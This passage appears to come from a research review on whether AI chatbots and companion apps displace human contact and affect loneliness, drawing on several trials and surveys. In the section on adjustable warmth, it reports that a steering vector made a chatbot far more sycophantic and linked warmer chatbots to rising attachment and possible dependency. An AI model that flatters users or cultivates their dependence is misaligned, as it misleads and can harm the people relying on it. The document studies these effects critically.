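Some offices may have too many requests for help. Researchers use "collaborative overload" to describe the exhaustion of workers who spend so much time helping others and sitting in meetings that they struggle to do their own jobs. Chow and colleagues accept that an assistant could protect relationships by taking over routine questions. An accountant who answers the same question about expenses eight times a week may be much friendlier if six of those people ask a chatbot instead.

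Peter Pang, the technology chief of the start-up Creao AI, told Ito that now that AI agents do most of the work, he gets on better with his colleagues because they argue less. He spends about 10% of his working hours managing people, down from 60%. Pang's company sells AI agents, and he is describing his employees' relationships as their boss. Ito replies that small interactions build the goodwill people need in a serious disagreement and keep them from duplicating each other's work.

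An experiment at Procter and Gamble is often cited as hopeful evidence. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), had 776 of the company's professionals develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce outstanding ideas. People who used AI also felt more enthusiastic and less frustrated, so working with an assistant doesn't have to be lonely, at least over a single day.

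The result gives employers a reason to keep people working together when they want exceptional ideas, but to stop pairing them up when good ideas are enough, since one person with AI can match two without it. The experiment was too short to show whether colleagues who no longer need each other for such work stay in touch.

### People with no ties yet

Established colleagues can ask each other fewer questions and still draw on years of earlier favours, which a new employee doesn't have. According to the University of Amsterdam's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, newcomers who ask AI for help make steady progress with their tasks, while those who ask colleagues form closer bonds and feel more like part of the organisation. Asking also lets newcomers show that they respect a colleague's expertise, which may make the colleague like them more. In this respect they resemble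 Blau's junior professional, who gave admiration in return for advice.

FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports on a 2026 survey in which 38% of respondents said newer workers have fewer natural opportunities to build relationships because many routine interactions no longer happen. According to the survey, this doesn't establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

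Chow and colleagues suggest that AI puts junior staff's relationships at greater risk. In the scenarios with AI, junior workers scored about 0.5 points lower than managers on intention to seek help. But the study included only 21 managers, and this comparison can't show whether junior workers would have been just as reluctant without AI.

Students, like new employees, arrive with many questions and know few people. Chow and colleagues cite two studies by Irene Hou and others suggesting that students with access to generative AI ask their classmates and teachers for help less. The title of one, published in 2025, refers to the erosion of "student learning communities". A student who asks a classmate to explain a lecture may also get to know someone to sit with the following week.

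In *The Paradox of Help in the AI Age* (2025), Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, an American think tank, expects such losses to shrink people's networks, starting with weak ties. This matches the model of repeated favours, in which acquaintances stop helping each other long before close friends do. The main results of the deactivation experiment don't test this prediction because they don't separate contact with friends from contact with acquaintances.

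Newcomers may not be worse off for asking an assistant instead of a colleague. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but admitted that they now got better answers and learned faster.

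## Trials of companion chatbots

Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up their AI assistants for two weeks saw slightly more of other people. In trials of companion chatbots, researchers usually give people a chatbot to talk to instead, and measure whether they become less lonely.

On average, people feel less lonely straight after a conversation with a chatbot. Most trials find no clear change in loneliness or social life after several weeks of daily conversations, but the largest one found that people became lonelier and ate more dinners alone. Most of these trials used models released between 2022 and 2024, which are much less capable than current ones.

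### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from April 2023 in which people recruited online were asked to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. One group talked to Jessie, a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3, the predecessor to ChatGPT. A second group also talked to Jessie but had been told that it was a person. The other three groups texted another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Before and after the 15 minutes, everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a scale that ran up to 100.

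| What people did | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| Watched YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (could be chance) |
| Texted another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Talked to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a stranger did, by roughly 0.25 SD in each case. (The last row is harder to compare with the others, because the researchers left out the 63% of that group who realised they were talking to a machine.)

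This often-repeated result is based on only 54 people who talked to the chatbot and 46 who talked to another person. A rough calculation from the figures above and their margins of error suggests that either the chatbot or the person could have been about 7 points better than the other, a difference as large as the whole benefit. The chatbot's 3.7-point lead over YouTube could also be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that talking to a chatbot is better than sitting alone with one's thoughts, but much weaker evidence that it is as good as talking to a person.

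The human partner was also easy for a chatbot to match, because the two people were strangers paid to chat online for 15 minutes, with no reason to expect to meet again. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to chatbots, points out that human peers may also offer a connection to the other people those peers know.

### Why feeling heard seems to matter

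De Freitas and colleagues think the relief comes mainly from feeling heard, which they define as the sense that someone has understood one's thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, in May 2024 they had 1,381 people talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. One was a caring companion, another was a general assistant that helped with any topic in a formal, unemotional way, and the third helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

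Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to the companion and by 2.1 among those who talked to the general assistant, but didn't clearly change among those who talked to the third chatbot. Ratings of feeling heard were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively. People also thought the companion was more competent, such as at keeping track of the conversation, but in the researchers' analysis, feeling heard explained much more of the difference in loneliness than competence did.

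The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, though, not the feeling of being heard, so people who cheered up for another reason may have credited the chatbot with listening well. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, shows that neither talking about oneself nor being distracted for a while accounts for the whole effect.

If feeling heard is what helps, a chatbot can provide it, because people can feel heard without anyone knowing them, liking them or remembering them the next day. But people who talk to Jessie get only the receiving half of the exchanges that Blau described, because Jessie never needs them to listen in return.

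### Relief that doesn't build up

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial. This time Jessie used GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. People talked to it for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only answered the questions about loneliness. Loneliness fell after the conversations every day, on average from 36.6 points to 30.7.

The control group's loneliness scores averaged about 35 or 36 points over the week, estimated from how far they differed from the chatbot group's scores after its conversations. So before talking to Jessie, people in the chatbot group were no less lonely than people who never talked to it. The relief from one day's conversation seems to have gone by the next. Both groups gradually became less lonely over the week, which the researchers attributed to taking part in the study, perhaps because a daily check-in felt caring.

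Relief of this kind can be real but too brief to show up in a longer trial. If, for illustration, it lasted for one of the sixteen hours a person is awake, a drop of 5.9 points during that hour would lower the day's average by less than 0.4 points, or about 0.01 SD. None of the trials in this section could detect such a small change. A man might feel better every evening after talking to a chatbot but give the same answer as before when surveyed a month later about how often he feels left out.

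Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether the benefits would build up over two weeks. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have just left their friends behind. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers randomly assigned each student to text another first-year student, chat with a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and was instructed to listen actively and show empathy.

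404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Only the peer group's drop was statistically significant. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was a person or the chatbot, so the peer group wasn't simply texting more.

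Students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot Sam than after journaling, but the benefit didn't extend to how lonely they felt two weeks later. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so it is hard to attribute this result to a cold or clumsy chatbot.

Students were more likely to respond in kind when the other person expressed care than when Sam did. Li thinks this may be what the chatbot conversations lacked, telling UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This is the most direct support in these trials for the idea that people need to be needed, but it is still an interpretation, because the researchers didn't assign some students to give support and others only to receive it.

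Another possible explanation is that a fellow student might suggest going to the same party or turn up in the same lecture. The students who texted each other were the most likely to continue after the study. Either way, a university could copy the arrangement at little cost, and each pairing makes two students less lonely.

### When people see the chatbot as human

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a well-known companion app, or playing word games. Word games also take time and involve language, but they don't offer company. At the end of the trial, the groups didn't clearly differ in loneliness, relationships or social health, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether people felt they belonged in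 their community.

The trial had only about 90 people in each group, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was roughly 0.4 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of about 0.1 SD when people gave up their assistants. This trial could easily have missed an effect of that size in either direction.

The average also covered very different experiences. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, for example by agreeing that it was conscious, reported that talking to it had a bigger impact on their social interactions and on their relationships with family and friends. People who said at the start that they wanted company or support were more likely to see it this way. Guingrich and Graziano therefore suggest that wanting company leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, which in turn leads the conversations to affect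 how they deal with others.

"Impact" here means the size of Replika's effect, whether helpful or harmful. Participants rated the effect on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the neutral midpoint. Someone who thought Replika had greatly helped her marriage would get the same score as someone who thought it had greatly damaged his. The ratings were participants' own opinions, and nobody randomly assigned them to see the chatbot as human. Participants who were more enthusiastic about the study might have given higher ratings to everything.

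### Heavy users were lonelier, but why?

A trial reported in early 2025 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did not show that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, although newspapers and other researchers still cite it as evidence that it does.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the topics, making nine groups: personal matters, impersonal matters such as how history shaped technology, or anything participants liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

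The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. But this result came from comparing people who had chatted for the same length of time, which partly undoes the random assignment. People with the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text for 4.4. Someone who spent six minutes a day on voice was therefore typical of the voice group, while someone who spent six minutes on text was unusually keen. That keenness, rather than the voice, might explain any difference between them. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

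People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. The researchers didn't assign these people to chat for longer, so this correlation may have another cause. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may be lonelier by the end of the month, see fewer of their mutual friends and spend half an hour a night talking to ChatGPT, although the chatbot caused none of it.

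The correlation could still reflect real harm, and loneliness and companion chatbot use could each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year to look for such a cycle, though its participants, too, chose for themselves whether to use AI for companionship.

Average loneliness and the time people spent with others also fell slightly over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as possible causes.

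The project included a separate OpenAI study, led by Jason Phang, that described how to detect emotional cues in conversations automatically and estimate how long people spend chatting. Researchers can use these methods to find out which users have emotional conversations, and for how long, but not what those users' lives would be like without the conversations. Four of the eleven researchers who ran the trial also worked at OpenAI.

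### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly one model tried to form a relationship with its user, rather than comparing a chatbot with something else. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, describes emotions and experiences as if it had them, shares more about "itself" over time and shows interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one answers politely and stays on topic.

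The simplest way to get such behaviour is to write it into the chatbot's instructions, but users can override those instructions, for instance by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. The researchers instead changed the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. Like other language models, it turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers to produce a reply.

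The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a detached one. From these they trained a single list of numbers, v, called a steering vector. Adding it at one of the middle layers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes detached replies more likely. If h is what the layer normally passes on, the adjusted model passes on

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The trial used five settings, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, much as a drug trial might test several doses.

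In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to discuss personal matters and half to debate British politics, and gave half of all participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

People found the warmer versions (λ above 0) more engaging than the colder ones, but not more helpful. They liked the model most at a λ of 0.5 and less at full strength, when it may have come across as fake or overbearing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies released from 2023 to 2025. The models became more relationship-seeking over time, and the typical 2025 model behaved like their own model at a λ of about 0.3, not far from the most appealing setting.

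The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning quicker to affirm what its user says. Scores on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the vector's setting rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than the trial used. People may therefore have been responding partly to flattery.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, which means enjoying it, and wanting it, which means feeling an urge to have it again. People normally want what they like, but in addiction they can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. For example, a smoker may no longer enjoy most cigarettes but still crave the next one.

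After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm chatbots and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. People also felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, especially if it was warm.

Yet people's attachment grew. Each week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. This sadness rose over the month in every group, but it rose faster among people who talked to the warm versions and averaged 6 points higher among them. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did.

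Kirk and colleagues then looked at how liking and wanting changed in each person. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency.

The pattern was more common among people with a warm chatbot. The researchers estimate that one more person will show it for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, which raises the share from roughly 21% to 25%. Among people who had a warm chatbot and discussed personal matters, the estimate was one extra person in 11, compared with those who had a cold chatbot and discussed politics.

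This number is best read as an early warning about design, not as one user in 23 becoming addicted. About a fifth of the people with a cold chatbot also showed the pattern, and fairly small changes in someone's ratings could be enough to produce it. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to finish a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. The result for warmth alone was also borderline, because it was significant only on a one-sided test, which checked for an increase but not a decrease.

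The researchers found no sign that the conversations improved people's lives, which would make attachment matter less, or harmed them, which would make it matter more. They measured social health with questionnaires on loneliness and social connectedness, and emotional health with questionnaires on mood, anxiety and wellbeing. After a month, people with warm chatbots scored 0.04 SD higher on social health than those with cold ones and exactly the same on emotional health. The margins of error exclude a difference of more than about 0.1 SD on social health and 0.05 SD on emotional health, so these null results are much firmer than the one for Replika.

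People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) at the end than those who argued about politics, although they had found their conversations more engaging at first.

### More dinners alone

The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), took place in France in early 2026. The researchers asked half of a large sample of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI system for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Participants chose which system to use, so unlike most earlier trials, this one tested the systems people were using at the time.

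*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study of 12,365 participants. Those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. They also spent less time with friends and family in person and ate more dinners alone, yet they described their conversations as pleasant.

A trial this large can detect very small effects. In their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget and colleagues expected to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations with 8,000 people. The result is therefore better evidence that daily personal conversations can do some harm than that the harm is large.

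Participants knew which group they were in, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which could have biased their answers. But people who make an effort every day for a month usually want to believe it did them good, and these participants reported the opposite. The number of dinners someone eats alone is also less open to interpretation than a rating of loneliness.

It is less clear that AI itself was the cause. The comparison group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of thinking about personal problems every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody. Keeping a diary might have the same effect. Kirk and colleagues' finding about personal and political conversations fits this explanation, since both groups talked to AI and only the topic differed.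 A third French group that wrote about personal matters without AI would have helped to settle the question.

Still, the French trial and the one by Zhao and colleagues support each other. People saw less of others after taking up AI conversations in one trial, and more of others after giving up AI in the other. Participants in the two trials mostly used AI for different purposes, which makes it less likely that a quirk of either design produced both results.

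### Compared with what?

Many of the apparent contradictions between these trials come from their comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Length | How people with the chatbot fared |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 15 minutes | Less lonely |
| Texted a stranger | 15 minutes | About as much relief |
| Texted a fellow student | 2 weeks | Did not become less lonely, while the students who texted each other did |
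| Kept a one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | No difference in loneliness |
| Played word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
| Used a colder version of the same chatbot | 4 weeks | No difference in social or emotional health |
| Carried on as usual | 4 weeks | Lonelier, with more dinners alone |

Doing nothing for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so any alternative looks better by comparison. In the first experiment, the chatbot, Jessie, did almost 12 points better than doing nothing, 4 points better than YouTube and no better than a stranger. These figures all describe the same conversations, so both a company selling companion apps and a critic of them could truthfully cite a result that supports their case.

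A trial that compares one chatbot with another can't detect an effect they share equally. If talking to any chatbot for a month made people slightly lonelier, the warm and cold groups would both become lonelier, and the comparison wouldn't show it. Kirk and colleagues' result therefore doesn't conflict with the French one. It shows that making a chatbot warmer didn't help or harm people's social health, but it doesn't show that using one is harmless.

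To get around this, Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation with AI and returned a month later. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters with AI all month. This suggests that the conversations neither helped nor harmed emotional health, a milder result than the French one. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and the conversations were short.

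Trials with no comparison group provide the weakest evidence. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and became less lonely. That is encouraging, but people in De Freitas and colleagues' control group also became less lonely over a week in which they only answered questions.

The right comparison depends on what a person would otherwise do. A student surrounded by other new arrivals might well talk to another student, while a housebound man whose only visitor is a nurse might spend the afternoon alone, which is closer to the 15 minutes of doing nothing. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC study, thinks chatbots could be more valuable for isolated people, such as some older adults. Few participants in these trials were that isolated, so an average effect near zero, or slightly below it, may not apply to isolated people.

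These trials give some reason to doubt that more warmth or a better memory would be enough to change the results, though better models might. Sam already expressed more empathy than the students did. People liked Kirk and colleagues' warmest version less than the moderately warm one, and giving the chatbot a memory made little difference to most of their results. The people who became lonelier were those in France, who had the newest systems.

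## Long-term companion use and time spent with people

Friendships usually take longer than a month to fade. A man who spends his evenings with a chatbot might turn down two invitations in March, receive fewer in April and notice only in the autumn that the invitations have stopped. The trial by Fang and colleagues and the French trial each lasted four weeks, which was too short to detect most of such a gradual decline. Short trials can also miss slow benefits, such as a shy student gaining the confidence to join a club.

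Few people would use or give up a companion chatbot for a year because a researcher asked them to, so researchers study longer periods by surveying people who decide for themselves whether to use one, then surveying them again months later.

Repeated surveys can show which change came first. Feeling lonely in August can't have caused someone to use a chatbot more in April. Researchers can also compare each person's loneliness with that person's usual level, so that lasting differences between people, such as shyness, don't distort the result. But something else may also have changed over the same period. Slowly worsening depression might lead someone to talk to a chatbot more in April and feel lonelier in August, even if the chatbot did no harm.

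Following people who don't use chatbots also helps, because people were talking less even before chatbots became popular. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, recordings of more than 2,000 people suggest that the number of words people spoke each day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. If companion users talk to others less after a year, people who don't use chatbots may too.

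### Does loneliness come before the chatbot?

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

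People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next survey, four months later. People who had increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This suggests that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, the link held in only one direction. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't clearly make them feel less connected later.

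Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure reflects a more stable part of how people see themselves. For example, a man who talks to a chatbot all winter may say he has felt cut off since Christmas but still think of himself as someone with good friends. If Dunn is right, a few months of chatbot use could change how cut off people say they have felt recently without changing whether they see themselves as having good friends.

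The result for emotional isolation could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution, and the effect is less convincing because it appeared on only one of two related measures. Both measures concern how people feel, so the study doesn't show whether they spent less time with others.

Even if loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, the effect needn't keep growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of loneliness leads to 0.2 points more chatbot use four months later, and each extra point of use leads to 0.2 points more loneliness four months after that. One point of loneliness would add only 0.04 points of loneliness after eight months and 0.0016 after sixteen. On average, people in the study used chatbots for social purposes about as often at the end of the year as at the start, which fits a weak cycle better than one that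 keeps growing.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as breakups and moving house. People who had been through one didn't use chatbots more afterwards, so such events probably don't explain the results. A slowly worsening depression could still explain them, because it wouldn't appear on a list of events.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of an even longer period. Researchers led by the Finnish university compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with those from the year after. The users came to write more about relationships, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who hadn't mentioned Replika.

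The researchers call this evidence causal because they matched the users with similar people. But many of the 18 companion users they interviewed had turned to AI when they were lonely or grieving, or when a relationship broke down. Matching people on their old posts can't fully account for a bereavement the week before someone downloads the app. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks constant support makes human relationships seem like more effort, so that over time "people stop reaching out". That would be displacement, but Reddit posts don't record how often people see their friends.

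### What Character.AI users say about their lives

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as film heroes and therapists. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American Character.AI users. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but just over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

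People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship rated their wellbeing about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than people who used them as intensively for other reasons. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the difference may exist because unhappy people were more likely to look for company on the app.

Confiding in the chatbots was also associated with lower wellbeing among people who used them mainly for companionship. This surprised the researchers, because people usually feel better after confiding in each other. They suggest that confiding in a chatbot is different because it can't confide in return and may respond badly to someone in distress.

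However, the people who confided the most may already have been struggling. In the chats that some participants shared, the most personal conversations were largely about emotional distress, and nearly a fifth involved suicidal thoughts. The link with confiding also disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from how people described their chatbots rather than from their stated main reason for using them.

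### Less time with people a year later

For a second study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the share who described their chatbots as some kind of companion rose from 52% to 66%. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, so people who start using chatbots for entertainment may come to treat them more like friends.

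In the second survey, people reported how much time they had spent with others in person over the past week. Those who scored one standard deviation (SD) higher on intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 SD less time with others. (The intensity score combined daily time on the app with questions such as whether people would be sorry to lose their chatbots.) Using chatbots for companionship was associated with 0.14 SD less time with others, and confiding in them with 0.15 SD less. These differences are small. The largest accounts for about 3% of the variation in time spent with others in person.

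People who spent more time with others also had higher wellbeing, by about 0.15 SD for each standard deviation of extra time. Multiplying the two figures shows how much wellbeing intensive users might lose by seeing less of others:

0.17 × 0.15 ≈ 0.025 SD

In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced contact explains less than a third of the link between heavier chatbot use and lower wellbeing. This doesn't support their conclusion that reduced contact is the main explanation. After they accounted for contact, intensive users still scored about 0.06 SD lower on wellbeing. That difference was no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't mean it was zero.

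It is also unclear whether the chatbots reduced contact. The researchers asked about contact only in the second survey, so they don't know whether it had fallen, and they compared it with chatbot use at that time, not a year earlier. Lower contact may have led to chatbot use instead. For example, a woman who starts working from home may see fewer people and so talk to a chatbot at lunch. The French trial is better evidence that chatbot use can be the cause, because its researchers assigned the AI conversations at random.

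Chatbot use at the start of the year barely predicted wellbeing at the end, once the researchers allowed for current use. When they estimated use at various points during the year, earlier use was more weakly linked to final wellbeing. We would expect this if people's current circumstances affected both their chatbot use and their wellbeing, but it could also mean that only recent use matters.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, most of whom had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive chatbot users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, so happy, intensive users were especially likely to be missing. This could make intensive use look worse than it is. The researchers adjusted for this, but only with information from the first survey.

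If companion chatbots reduce contact between people, they also affect people who don't use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends an evening with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses company and support too. In Karnataka, villagers who were unlikely to borrow lost ties after the lenders arrived. To find out whether chatbots have a similar effect, researchers would have to survey users' friends and families as well.

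### Practising on a chatbot

Some people expect companion chatbots to increase contact between people in the long run. A shy person can use a chatbot to practise small talk, an apology or asking someone out, without being laughed at or gossiped about if it goes badly. If this makes them more confident, they may spend more time with people.

Many of the young people in Common Sense Media's survey already practised with AI. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and her colleagues tested whether such practice leads to real conversations. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI system, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and they weren't disappointed when the other person was less agreeable than the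 AI.

This is direct evidence that AI can lead to contact between people, at least in one conversation. It is less clear that people need AI for this. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to start, and people might manage that just as well with pen and paper or a patient friend.

PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer study, in which students who talked to Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group one, three and five months later. They had also become more confident about dealing with people, though greater confidence doesn't always lead to more contact. These results conflict with Folk and Dunn's finding on emotional isolation, perhaps because the students used Replika as part of an organised programme instead of turning to it when they felt low.

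*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and sorted them into seven profiles.

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | How they use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Low | Began out of curiosity and continued for emotional support |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | Below average | Have long conversations and think these help them with people |
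| Lonely light users | 15% | High | Want support and company, and often discuss personal problems |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | High | Want support and company, and socialise little |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Low | Mostly want practical help |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | High | Want company and trust few people |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Average | Have brief, casual chats |

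The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users both showed signs of problematic use, such as struggling to control it or feeling bad without the chatbot. But the fulfilled dependent users had adequate social lives and thought the chatbots improved their dealings with people, while the lonely moderate users preferred chatbots to people and were very lonely. This suggests that heavy use alone is a poor indicator of whether someone is withdrawing from others.

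The profiles are only a rough guide. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, they scored −0.04, meaning that people were, on average, slightly closer to a neighbouring group than to their own. The researchers also used loneliness to help form the groups, so we would expect some groups to be lonelier than others. Because they surveyed people only once, we don't know whether the fulfilled users had good social lives before they began talking to chatbots.

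Most people don't seem to start using companion chatbots to practice social skills. Improving those skills made up only about 7% of the reasons users gave for starting, far less than curiosity or entertainment.

### Do isolated people fare worse?

In a September 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang Qiyang, who studies learning at Singapore Management University, and two colleagues argue that both the hopeful and the worrying accounts may be right, but for different people (discussed in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide*, 2026). They expect well-connected people to get most of the benefits, for instance by practising for conversations with friends, while isolated people come to rely on chatbots instead of people. Companion chatbots could then increase social inequality even if their average effect were zero.

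Some evidence suggests that isolated people are more likely to turn to chatbots for company. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Character.AI users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were also slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship.

It is less clear that isolated people suffer more from the same kind of use. In the first Character.AI study, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and the difference was similar whether they had many confidants or few. The difference averaged about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale in this analysis, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could be more than twice as large among people with unusually few confidants.

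By contrast, intensive use went with higher wellbeing in the study's own figures, especially among people with small social networks. Wellbeing was about 0.36 points higher for each standard deviation of intensive use among people with small networks, and 0.14 points higher among those with large ones. Stanford HAI, however, reports that intensive use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks.

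The researchers interpret this pattern to mean that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. But the same pattern could equally arise if chatbots partly make up for not having friends. The intensity score also includes how proud people are of using chatbots, so it may partly measure enthusiasm. Among the 237 people whose chats the researchers analysed, intensity had no clear link with wellbeing.

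Liu and colleagues found another pattern that doesn't fit the argument. Longer conversations with chatbots were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who especially liked spending time with someone close to them, but not among those who liked it less. The result only just reached statistical significance. One explanation is that people with a close friend or partner give up more when they spend their evening talking to a chatbot.

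Even if chatbots affect everyone equally, isolated people could suffer more as a group because more of them use chatbots for company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this kind of use lowers each user's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, and that 30% of isolated people and 10% of well-connected people use chatbots this way. Isolated people would lose 0.03 SD on average, three times as much as well-connected people. The Character.AI studies can't show how large the real gap is, because everyone in them already used the app.

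The other half of the argument, that well-connected people benefit more, has a precedent in Kraut's follow-up research on the early internet, where people with plenty of support gained the most. The evidence on practising with AI is mixed. In the Common Sense Media survey, young people who found it hard to make friends were somewhat more likely than others to practise with AI, so this use isn't limited to people who make friends easily. But everyone in Dunn's experiment could think of someone they needed to talk to, whereas a person who has lost touch with everyone may practise regularly with a chatbot and still have nobody to call.

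## How easy support from AI changes conduct between people

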